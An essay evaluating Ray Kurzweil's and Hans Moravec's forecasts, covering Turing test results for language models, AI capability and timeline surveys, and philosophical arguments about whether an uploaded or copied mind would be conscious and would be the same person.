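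Dan Luu, a software engineer, gave a much lower figure of 7 per cent, but it isn't directly comparable with the others because he graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia rather than the 1999 book. His more useful criticism is that Kurzweil extends the shape of a curve without looking at what produces it. He cites Kurzweil's prediction that chip performance would continue its doubly exponential growth, made when semiconductor engineers already expected that growth to end.

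Five of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 were plainly false according to every assessor who rated them, and all five were about virtual reality or lifelike projected images. One reader of Armstrong's first assessment observed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation, for instance, became good enough for everyday use only shortly before 2019, and trends in the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect this. Carbon nanotube chips, by contrast, were not close to being available. If this pattern holds, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI deserves more trust than his date for robots in the bloodstream.

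Some people have suggested that Kurzweil is usually right but ten years early, because many of his predictions for 2009 looked true by 2019. A constant ten-year delay would explain this, and would move human-level AI to 2039 and the Singularity to 2055. But it would be explained equally well if the world had been changing at half the speed he expected since 1999, which would move the dates to 2059 and 2091. Neither correction is much use for forecasting AI if software has kept closer to his schedule than everything else.

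### The wager on 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test before the end of 2029. They made the bet through the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

Their test is much harder than most. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each hold typed conversations with four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. This takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then succeed in two ways:

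1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

If the judges can't tell the computer from the people and rank everyone at random, the computer has a one in four chance of each place, so it finishes in the top two about half the time (slightly more, because ties count in its favour). A perfectly humanlike machine could therefore fail the ranking about as often as it passed. A session has at least three such trials, and the published rules do not specify how many the computer must win. Ignoring ties, its chance of passing at least one of three trials is about seven in eight, but its chance of passing all three is only one in eight. A committee would have to settle the required number, with each man choosing one member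 and those two members choosing a third.

In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, supposedly passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil was unimpressed and predicted a long period of dubious claims before a convincing pass. In his film about the Singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the bet, but Kurzweil maintains that if he lost this narrowly, his view of the future would still be essentially correct. That would be a reasonable reply to someone who expected the test to stand for centuries.

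### Machines that pass for human

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games with two separate groups of participants. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would choose the machine half the time.

Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, over a real person in 73 per cent of its games when the researchers had instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent with the same instructions, which was not significantly different from chance. Without the persona, both models won less than 40 per cent. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, won 23 per cent, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, won 21 per cent without a persona.

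These results count as a pass of the test as most people describe it. The score of 73 per cent shows that GPT-4.5 matched what judges expected a stranger to sound like in a short chat, not that it was more human than a person. The persona's effect supports this reading, since the instructions changed the model's manner but not its abilities.

A later account from UC San Diego reports that models also pass in fifteen-minute conversations. Kapor's judges would have two hours with each candidate, enough to return to an earlier subject, teach the candidate something new or ask it to work through a long problem. Still, in September 2025, the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, stood at 85 per cent in Kurzweil's favour, with 524 people taking part.

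Forecasters on the same site gave only a 12 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. They seem to have thought acting competently in the world was a much harder problem than conversation, though both figures are a year old and different people may have answered the two questions.

### Is 2029 plausible for human-level AI?

In a passage that AI Impacts quotes from the 2005 book, Kurzweil expects computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". His assumption that passing the test would indicate general ability was reasonable in 2005, when no program came near passing, but the results of 2025 make it look doubtful.

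METR's time horizon is a more direct measure of useful ability. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a given rate. In May 2026, METR gave a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The system could therefore do about four in five tasks of that length, and would fail more often on longer ones. Such tasks also leave out most of what people do at work. When METR studied Anthropic later that year, people were still leading the research.

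The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what a panel of AI experts thought in April and May. It also surveyed superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that anyone can buy and that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
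- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, while superforecasters expected it in 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. These results are approximate because they combine medians from different questions, but they suggest that AGI is unlikely by 2029.

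The panel's forecasts seem too slow. At the start of the survey the best 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos came close, at 3.1 hours, before the survey closed. The same experts expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, so even at one doubling a year the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027.

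The panel's definition is also much more demanding than Kurzweil's test. A system could be better than most accountants, lawyers and programmers and still not meet the definition because it was mediocre at one other occupation. Kurzweil has a good chance of winning his bet, and he could easily win it while most experts still deny that AGI exists. Whether his forecast for 2029 was right would then depend on how people define "human-level", a problem of definition that also arose with the dozen computers.

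### Do forecasters predict their own rescue?

Critics often suspect futurists of predicting that technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds, and found that the predicted dates matched the years in which the colleagues would turn seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In Kelly's version, people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at the latest date that still falls within their lifetime.

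The evidence for this law was anecdotal, and a larger test did not support it. In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Many of the predicted dates fell well before or well after the end of the predictor's expected life. They did find that predictors tended to expect AI some 15 to 25 years from the time of writing.

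This doesn't quite refute Maes, because her colleagues were predicting uploading, which could save them personally, while many people in the larger study had no such stake in AI. Someone might be level-headed in predicting when machines will think but much less so in predicting when medicine will stop them from dying.

Kurzweil and Moravec both turned seventy in 2018, so neither fits the original pattern. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. Moravec would have been about 36 at his first forecast date, and he then moved that date decades later, which we would not expect if his forecasts were wishful thinking.

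The charge is more plausible for Kurzweil's forecasts about lifespan. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year, so that anyone who lived until then could in principle keep ahead of death indefinitely. Luu notes that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved this date from 2011 to 2029, a delay of 18 years in the 15 years since the first forecast. Luu also found that life expectancy was rising more slowly than Kurzweil's starting figure, by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the global increase came from poorer countries catching up, which does little to extend the lives of people who are already old.

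## Whether a mind can run on a machine

Moravec imagines an operation on a patient who lies awake with an open skull, beside a computer that has no program to run. A robot surgeon places a hand packed with microscopic machinery on the surface of the brain. The hand maps the chemistry of the first few millimetres and picks up the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a general knowledge of brain anatomy to write a program that models the top layer of tissue. The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

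The patient can also hold down a button that makes electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the tissue and send the program's output to the rest of the brain. "You should experience no difference," Moravec writes. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, sucks out the redundant cells and goes on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the old body dies.

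Whether the patient survives depends first on whether the finished program would be conscious, because a program with no experiences could hardly count as a survivor.

The button can't show whether the patient's conscious experience has stayed the same. If the program's output matches the tissue's, the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the patient will report no difference whether or not the experience has changed. The answer depends on whether someone's experience could change without affecting anything they say or think.

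### Functionalism and substrate independence

Functionalists define pain roughly as the state that injury causes and that makes a person wince, want relief and avoid the same injury in future. On this view, anything with such a state is in pain, whatever it is made of. If every mental state is like this, then a mind doesn't depend on a particular material (substrate independence) and could move from neurons to silicon.

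Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, makes the idea more precise. We describe a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation in enough detail to determine how they would behave, and are in corresponding states. Chalmers argues that functional isomorphs always have the same experiences.

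He regards this as a law of nature, not a definition of experience. He thinks we can coherently imagine an isomorph that feels nothing, just as we can imagine a world without relativity, but that none exists in our world. This claim is weaker than traditional functionalism, though it would be enough for Moravec's patient to stay conscious.

Many people find even the weaker claim absurd. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in principle organise itself like a brain, with each person acting as a component, and it seems bizarre that this would produce a single mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre for 10^11 neurons to produce a mind, yet they do. Since intuition doesn't settle the question, he offers an argument.

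### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's argument uses an operation much like Moravec's, with chips inside the brain instead of a program beside it:

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of you, called Robot, has no experiences.
2. There is then a series of cases between you and Robot. In each, a chip replaces one more neuron and does exactly the same job, so your organisation never changes.
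3. Along this series, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades gradually.
4. It does not vanish at a single step.
5. It does not fade gradually.
6. So Robot has experiences after all.

If experience vanished at a single step, then replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could wipe out an entire field of vision. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, since no known fundamental law contains such a jump.

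To explain what is wrong with gradual fading, Chalmers imagines Joe, someone halfway along the series, at a basketball game. Joe sees faint pink where you would see bright red, and hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. But because he has the same organisation as you, he admires the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He is sincere and reasons as well as you do, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than the alternative, that Joe's experience never faded.

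This argument shows at most that Robot experiences something. Robot might still see blue where you see red. To rule this out, Chalmers divides the series into ten stages. Nobody could get from red to blue in ten steps too small to notice, so at least one pair of neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. If you were at one of these stages, a surgeon could install the circuit from the other as a backup, with a switch. Flipping the switch back and forth would change your experience of an apple between red and blue, but you would notice nothing, because your organisation would stay the same.

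Chalmers calls this case "dancing qualia" and Joe's case "fading qualia". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The switch is much like Moravec's button, but Chalmers is more careful about what it could prove. He says there is no point in running the experiment because we already know the subject would report no change, although he adds that this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously.

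In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers predicts that partial replacement would persuade most people anyway. If your friends had silicon in their heads and behaved just as before, you would find it hard to believe that they no longer had minds. This is a plausible forecast about opinion, but people would form the same opinion even if their friends had lost their experiences.

### Where a critic can refuse

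A critic can deny that the series of cases is possible. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, mentions the philosopher Rosa Cao's doubts that silicon parts could interact properly with living neurons while keeping the organisation the same. Chalmers replies that his principle concerns only systems that share our organisation, so it would be true even if no silicon system could share it. This reply saves the principle, but Moravec's patient still needs a working replacement.

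A more damaging objection is that Joe's introspection could miss a real change in his experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, finds nothing absurd in this if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same. Chalmers acknowledges that some blind people insist they can see, but he says their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works normally. Block objects that this begs the question, because Joe's introspection is failing completely and we can call him healthy only if we assume that having a healthy person's organisation is enough.

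Block's objection seems right. In ordinary life, a large change in experience comes with a change in how the brain functions, so people usually notice it. Our normal accuracy is therefore weak evidence about someone whose experience changes while their brain functions as before. But anyone who uses this reply has to accept that their own colour experiences could be switching back and forth now. The molecules in a brain change constantly, and if experience depended on such details, nobody would notice the effect.

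Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, tries to avoid Joe's predicament by denying that experience must either fade or vanish. He supposes that the experience of the game is a large-scale pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same but becomes less clearly a pattern of brain activity, much as there is no exact point at which a person becomes bald. On this view, it is indeterminate midway along the series whether Joe has the full, vivid experience or none at all. In neither case does he have a faint pink experience to be wrong about.

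This reply is ingenious, but many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that it can be indeterminate whether someone is conscious. It is hard to imagine being Joe on this account. The reply also has to assume that each experience is a pattern across the whole brain. Otherwise, replacing part of the brain could produce a different, duller experience. In the 2024 version, Mogensen calls his reliance on this assumption the reply's greatest weakness. He argues only that we should be less confident that silicon can be conscious, not that it cannot be.

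Mogensen also reports that in 1995 Chalmers considered dancing qualia the stronger argument, but that he now prefers fading qualia.

### What the argument would not cover

Even a successful replacement argument applies only to systems that share a brain's detailed organisation, but Moravec wants to go further. His *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes another version of the operation, in which the surgeon models clumps of about 100 neurons and sometimes combines several models into a single, more efficient program. Moravec compares this shortcut to a trick of the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, who added the numbers from 1 to 100 by grouping them into fifty pairs that each make 101. He thinks a mind would survive any such rewriting because "Soul is in the mathematical equivalence".

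A rewritten program could give the same responses as a brain without going through the same internal steps, just as Gauss got the right answer without doing most of the additions. Chalmers's argument does not show that such a program would have the same experiences, or any. It also does not rule out that a change of speed could alter experience, because a much faster circuit could not simply replace a slow one in a working brain. This matters for Moravec's patient, who soon sets the new mind to run a thousand times faster, but Chalmers considers it unlikely that speed alone would alter experience.

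The machines that Kurzweil and Moravec expect to match human abilities don't have to copy anyone's brain. The replacement argument therefore supports uploading much better than it supports the idea of conscious robots or chatbots.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against conscious programs in 1980. He imagines himself in a locked room with a book of rules for answering questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. People pass in Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. He concludes that following a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a program specifies only how to manipulate symbols, not what they mean.

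In April 1999 Searle used this argument against *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books. He added a chess version, in which a man who has never heard of chess wins games by following a rule book. Searle was willing to suppose that all of Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power would come true, but he thought more power would bring us no closer to a conscious machine. He argued that a computer simulation of a brain no more produces consciousness than a simulation of a stomach digests pizza.

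Kurzweil answered in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed the following month. He said the man in the room is only the central processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would need. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, makes the same point. He estimates that the man would need about 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation, and argues that the understanding would lie in the changing symbols in his mountain of paper.

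Searle replied that if the man has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, neither does the whole system. In 1980 he had also suggested that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, leaving no larger system outside him. But a system can have abilities that its parts lack, as brains do, and a man who had memorised the program might contain a second mind whose thoughts he doesn't share. The Chinese room therefore doesn't prove that the system fails to understand, though Kurzweil and Moravec showed only that asking the man can't settle whether it does.

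The dispute about simulation is more productive. Kurzweil said he was describing a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain's powers, like an artificial stomach that really digests food. Searle replied that this phrase obscures the problem, because a calculator is functionally equivalent to a person in the answers it gives but has none of the conscious thoughts that go with doing sums.

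A simulation has some properties of the thing it simulates but lacks others. Chalmers notes that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. In a discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really adds. These examples don't settle whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition. Chalmers thinks it is like addition because of the replacement argument, so anyone who rejects that argument needs another reason to agree with him.

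Searle allowed that something not made of neurons could be conscious. In 1999 he saw no objection in principle to an artificial brain with a different chemistry, and in an earlier letter to The New York Review of Books he had denied believing that transistors are the wrong material. An artificial brain would need whatever causal powers let real brains produce consciousness, and he denied that running a program guarantees those powers. His objection applies directly to Moravec's operation, in which a program takes over from the brain, but less clearly to one in which working parts replace neurons one for one.

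Searle used this distinction effectively against Kurzweil, who had cited brain implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease as early steps in gradually replacing the brain. Searle pointed out that Kurzweil was giving up the claim that only the software matters, since an implant acts physically on the brain. The implants are also poor evidence about consciousness, because a cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve and the patient's own brain does the hearing.

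Searle did consider full replacement in a 1992 book. He imagined a patient who goes blind as chips replace his neurons, and who wants to cry out but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that no physical process in the patient could correspond to this horror, because the remaining neurons do what they always did and the chips do what the lost neurons would have done. This reply is strong, and Searle would do better to say that the patient never notices the loss, which returns us to the case of Joe.

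### Penrose and non-computable thought

The physicist Roger Penrose denies that a computer could even behave as a brain does, which Searle was willing to grant. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for basic arithmetic, a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argues that a mathematician who trusts the rules can nevertheless see that the statement is true. Since the same applies to any other such set of rules, he concludes that no program can capture human mathematical understanding.

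Penrose infers that the brain uses some physical process that computers cannot simulate. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this process involves quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. If he is right, Moravec's surgeon would at some point be unable to adjust the program so that its signals matched the tissue's. This makes Penrose's claim easier to test than most claims about consciousness.

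The usual reply is that we can see that Gödel's statement is true only if we know that the rules are consistent. If a complicated program described our own reasoning, we might be unable to tell that it was consistent, or even to recognise it as ours. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so their reasoning may not be consistent. As for the physics, Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states in microtubules would break down within about 10^−13 seconds, far too quickly to affect the firing of neurons, though Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions.

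Chalmers finds little evidence that neurons do anything non-computable. He adds that if they did, his principle would still hold, but no ordinary program could be a functional isomorph of a brain. Penrose has therefore identified a way uploading could fail, but he gives little reason to think it will.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory in 2004. He starts from features of experience, such as its unity, and asks what a physical system would need in order to have them. He answers that its parts must affect one another in a way that gives the whole causal powers beyond those of the separate parts. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is the amount of causal structure that would be lost if we cut the system in two where the cut does the least damage.

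In an ordinary computer, each transistor directly affects only a few others at each step. According to Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch, the hardware therefore breaks up into many small parts with very little Φ, whatever program it runs. A perfect emulation of your brain would describe how your neurons affect one another, but the transistors running it would not affect one another in that way. The emulation could say everything you would say without experiencing anything. Hardware with a physical connection for each connection between the brain's neurons might be conscious.

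This is the most precise case against Moravec's operation, and it distinguishes two procedures that the replacement argument treats alike. If each neuron is replaced by its own chip with the same connections, experience may well continue, but if a conventional computer gradually takes over the chips' work, experience should dwindle while the person goes on talking normally. Chalmers would say that this person is in the same position as Joe. Defenders of the theory can accept that, because they think people can report experiences they don't have.

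Accepting Joe makes the theory hard to test, since experiments on consciousness rely on what people report. Critics have pointed out that for any network with feedback loops, someone could in principle build one without loops that responds identically over any fixed period. The theory assigns the second network a Φ of zero, but no behavioural experiment over that period could show which network was conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large enough grid of very simple logic gates could have more Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Researchers still disagree about whether the theory is worth pursuing, and in 2023 more than a hundred of them signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. The theory seems too uncertain to rule out uploading, but it is a reason to worry about methods that destroy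 the brain first.

### Seth and the living brain

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that computation is probably not enough for consciousness and that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current paths but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. In an essay that won the 2025 Berggruen prize, Seth called consciousness "more likely a property of life than of computation" (described in Gardels, 2026, *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*).

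Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an introduction to an interview with Seth, gives a reason to doubt that a mind can run on a machine. Some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, the chemistry that keeps cells alive, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to simulate metabolism too. Supporters of uploading could add metabolism to the model, but a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, just as Searle's simulated stomach digests nothing. If being alive is part of what makes us conscious, the simulation would not be conscious, however detailed it was.

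In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner is sympathetic to Seth's approach but observes that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them, Seth's argument would tell engineers what to build rather than rule out machine consciousness. The replacement argument is also a problem for Seth. If being alive matters to experience but doesn't affect the signals between neurons, a patient whose neurons are replaced could lose all experience without being able to notice. If it does affect the signals, a good replacement must reproduce that effect, and Seth would need to explain why this isn't enough for experience.

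Moravec's machines might meet some of Seth's conditions. In *After Life*, Moravec expects later robots to combine many materials, "including, where appropriate, living biological materials". He included these materials only where they would be useful, but if Seth is right, they might be essential for consciousness.

### Kurzweil: no test can settle it

In his answer to Searle, Kurzweil wrote that "we cannot penetrate subjective experience with objective measurement". He expects that machines will claim to be conscious and that people will believe them, which is a forecast about opinion. Searle complained that this misses the point, since he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious". The complaint is stronger now that chatbots learn from human writing, in which people often describe their experiences.

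Opinion has not yet settled as Kurzweil expected. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that "AIs are not conscious". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects a large share of researchers, perhaps most, to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. The two disagree about what would count as evidence, so more capable machines alone may not lead them to agree.

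Kurzweil is probably right that there is no direct test for consciousness, but this is an awkward position for someone who recommends merging with machines. The replacement argument is some reassurance for a patient whose chips copy existing neurons, but Kurzweil wants to add capacity that neurons never provided. If the added capacity were unconscious, he couldn't find that out by measuring it.

### Moravec: minds by interpretation

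Moravec thinks he can explain what Kurzweil leaves as a mystery. In his letter about Searle's review, he says we can view a machine either as a mechanism or as something with thoughts and feelings. When we view other people as having thoughts and feelings, we also see them as able to attribute thoughts and feelings. He argues that a machine with this ability could attribute them to itself, and would then have an inner life regardless of what anyone else believed.

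In *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec (1999) illustrates this with a conscious program living in a virtual world inside a sealed computer. An accident kills its creator and destroys the only device for communicating with it. Years later somebody finds the creator's notes and builds another device, and the program tells a long story about its life in the meantime. Moravec concludes that the program was its own observer all along.

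Searle would object that a self-attribution is only more symbols, which need someone to give them meaning. He holds that even computation depends on an observer, since a circuit has changing voltages but adds numbers only for people who read them as numbers. Moravec largely agrees that computation depends on interpretation, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that every possible interpretation is as real as any other, including those in which a mind interprets itself.

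Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had independently seen that if minds exist by interpretation, a rock seems to be conscious. A rock contains an enormous number of moving atoms. With a big enough table, we could match each successive state of the atoms to a state of somebody's brain, and so interpret the rock as a mind. Putnam, who had once championed the interpretive view, gave it up partly for this reason.

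In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1998) accepts that even a rock can be interpreted as containing minds. He argues that these minds exist and make complete sense to themselves, but have no effect on our lives because we could never find the right interpretation among the astronomical number of meaningless ones. He compares them to the interesting books in a library that contains every possible sequence of letters, where finding a book takes as much work as writing it. In his view, minds are abstract patterns, like numbers, and brains, robots and books are all ways of looking at them.

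He is right that an idea can be strange without being false, but functionalists have a less extravagant reply. On Chalmers's definition, a system has a given organisation only if its parts depend on one another in the right way, so that a different state or input would have led to a different result. The table matches what the atoms happened to do, but it does not make them respond as a brain would have in other circumstances, so the computation comes from the table or its author rather than from the atoms.

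Moravec cannot easily use this reply, because he wants minds to survive almost any change of form, even being written down in a book. His view also has disturbing moral implications. If all possible suffering already exists in the realm of patterns, a person who runs a simulation of someone in agony only observes that pain rather than causing it. Moravec accepts this and says that cruelty to people and robots matters more than cruelty to fictional characters because it is more likely to have bad consequences in our own future.

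Moravec's view even makes his operation less important. If every possible mind exists in some interpretation of a rock, the patient's mind already exists there before the operation begins. The surgeon's work would only keep that mind where the rest of us could talk to it.

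## Whether a copy of your mind would be you

Even if the program in Moravec's operation is conscious, it could be a new person with the patient's memories, and it would claim to be the patient either way.

Moravec distinguishes two views of what survival requires. Body identity is the view that a person is the particular stuff of a human body, and lasts only while there is "continuity of body stuff". Pattern identity, his own view, is that a person is the pattern and process going on in that body, and he calls the rest "mere jelly".

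Moravec's test case is an imaginary matter transmitter. It scans a person, removes their atoms one at a time and sends a description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from a local supply of atoms. Anyone who believes in body identity should think this machine kills the person. Moravec thinks the person travels with the description and never stops existing.

### The argument from changing matter

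Kurzweil's main argument for pattern identity, which Moravec also gives in *Mind Children*, starts from the fact that bodies replace their atoms:

1. Your body constantly replaces the matter in it.
2. You survive this.
3. So you are not that matter.
4. What lasts is the pattern.
5. So you are the pattern.
6. The same pattern could exist in other matter.
7. So you could survive as a copy made of other matter.

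The first premise is roughly true. Kurzweil (2020), in *Who am I — What am I*, says that even long-lived cells such as neurons replace their molecules within weeks. This is an exaggeration, since the DNA in most cortical neurons is about as old as the person, and some proteins last for years. But few people would expect to die if the atoms in their DNA were gradually replaced too, so the exaggeration hardly affects the argument.

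The argument wrongly treats the pattern as the only thing that lasts. A living organism also lasts while its atoms are replaced. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, where the water changes every millisecond but the pattern persists for years. If someone dug an identical channel in another country and put identical rocks in it, the water would make the same pattern, but there would be two streams. The comparison shows that a thing can survive a gradual change of matter, but Kurzweil needs to show that it can survive as a copy.

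This gap is easy to miss because Moravec defines body identity as "continuity of body stuff", which could mean either keeping the same atoms or replacing them gradually while the body stays alive. The turnover of atoms refutes only the first version, which Chalmers describes as an extreme view that perhaps nobody holds.

The pattern also changes, as Kurzweil admits. An adult's brain has a very different pattern from the one it had at age five, so a person can't be one exact arrangement. This gives Kurzweil a good reply to the worry that no copy could be perfect. In his 2001 essay, he says that a copy would be good enough if it differed from the original no more than the original changes in a minute. But the changing pattern also suggests that a person is a developing process, which a copy may or may not continue. Moravec's phrase "the pattern and the process" covers both, but a copy made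 while the original keeps running has the same pattern without being the same process.

### Kurzweil meets his copy

Kurzweil found this problem himself. In the 2001 essay he imagines that somebody scans his brain while he sleeps, creates a new Ray from the scan, and tells him as good news that "we won't be needing your old brain anymore". He wishes the new Ray well but concludes that the copy isn't him, because he is still there and might never have learned that the copy existed.

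Kurzweil reasons that if somebody copied him and destroyed the original, that would be the end of him. Gradual replacement leads to the same result, a nonbiological Ray and no biological one, so it must also be the end of him, even though his friends would only ever have seen one Ray. But his body already replaces its particles. He wonders whether someone very similar is constantly taking his place, and leaves the question open.

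Two procedures can have the same result even though a person survives only one of them, because survival depends on what happens in between. If a shopkeeper dies and his identical twin takes over, the twin may be just like the shopkeeper would have been, but the shopkeeper is still dead. If Kurzweil ignores this history, he has to conclude that nobody survives an ordinary month, which is a good reason to reject the assumption that procedures with the same result must have the same effect on survival.

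Kurzweil moves towards this answer in his later books. In *The Singularity Is Near* he repeats the dilemma, saying that "perhaps" he is a pattern that persists over time. In *How to Create a Mind* he decides that identity survives as long as the pattern of information continues, and that the pattern can change gradually and move to a different material. He returns to the cases in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, where he calls the copy "You 2", and keeps roughly the same view. This view suits his forecast of a merger that adds to a living brain over many years, but it gives much less reassurance to someone who hopes to survive as a scanned copy.

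### One message in many books

Moravec has no such doubts about duplicates. His example is the message "I am not jelly", which passes from his brain through a computer and into many books. He says there is still only one message, and that it survives until the last copy is gone and nobody can remember it. If people are like messages, two receivers could each produce you.

Philosophers call the message a type and each printed copy a token. The word "banana", for instance, contains three tokens of one type, the letter a. Moravec in effect claims that a person is a type. He adds that a person is also a process, so two active copies will have different experiences and gradually become two people. This has some startling consequences:

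- If two receivers each produce a copy and someone instantly kills one of them, nobody has died.
- If both copies live for a year first, killing either one is murder.
- If you die in an accident but have a recent backup, you lose only what has happened to you since you made it.

Moravec compares the fear of dying when you have a backup to the fear of flying. He calls it an "evolutionary hangover" from a time when each person had only one copy. But as the technician approaches the copy in the left-hand receiver, that copy seems to have a reasonable objection, because its experiences will end even though the copy on the right will go on having them. This objection doesn't depend on whether the two have had time to form different memories.

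Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, argues that people can't be types, because types don't change and people do. When someone rearranges square rows of chairs into a circle, the chairs lose the square pattern, but the pattern itself doesn't change. A person does change, for example by falling asleep, and so is at best a thing that has a pattern. Olson accepts that people have patterns, but so does every object, and this doesn't explain how any of them could move into a computer.

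He also describes two societies that each have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death. The British society wants a replica to answer its questions, because it thinks the man himself has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants to bring back the real Wittgenstein to attract tourists. Both would have to load the same information into the same sort of computer. If people are patterns, the two projects are the same, and the British society's scruples make no sense.

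Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, accepts that uploading preserves the type and loses the token, but argues that the token may still have good reason to think uploading is worth that loss. This seems more honest than Moravec's position. Someone could reasonably want their character and projects to continue without them, just as people care about their children and their work. But they would be choosing a legacy rather than the survival Moravec promised.

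### Why two copies cannot both be you

Survival requires numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing, not just being alike as identical twins are. Chalmers points out that a perfect twin, with the same organisation and experiences as you, would still be someone else. So even if the replacement argument about consciousness succeeds, it can't settle whether you would survive.

Numerical identity also requires that if A is B, and A is C, then B is C. Suppose A is you, and a scanner destroys your brain and creates B and C in separate computers. B could be awake while C is asleep, so B is not C, and they can't both be you. Since they came about in the same way, nothing seems to make one of them you rather than the other. Olson calls this the branching problem. It is a difficulty even for someone who plans to make only one copy, because the procedure that produces B is the same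 whether or not C exists.

One response is that copying preserves you as long as only one person ends up with your memories. Olson points out that, on this view, a scan that left your brain unharmed would kill you, because two people would then have your memories. If Martians were copying your mind right now, you would vanish in the middle of a sentence, and a new person with your body and memories would finish it without anyone noticing.

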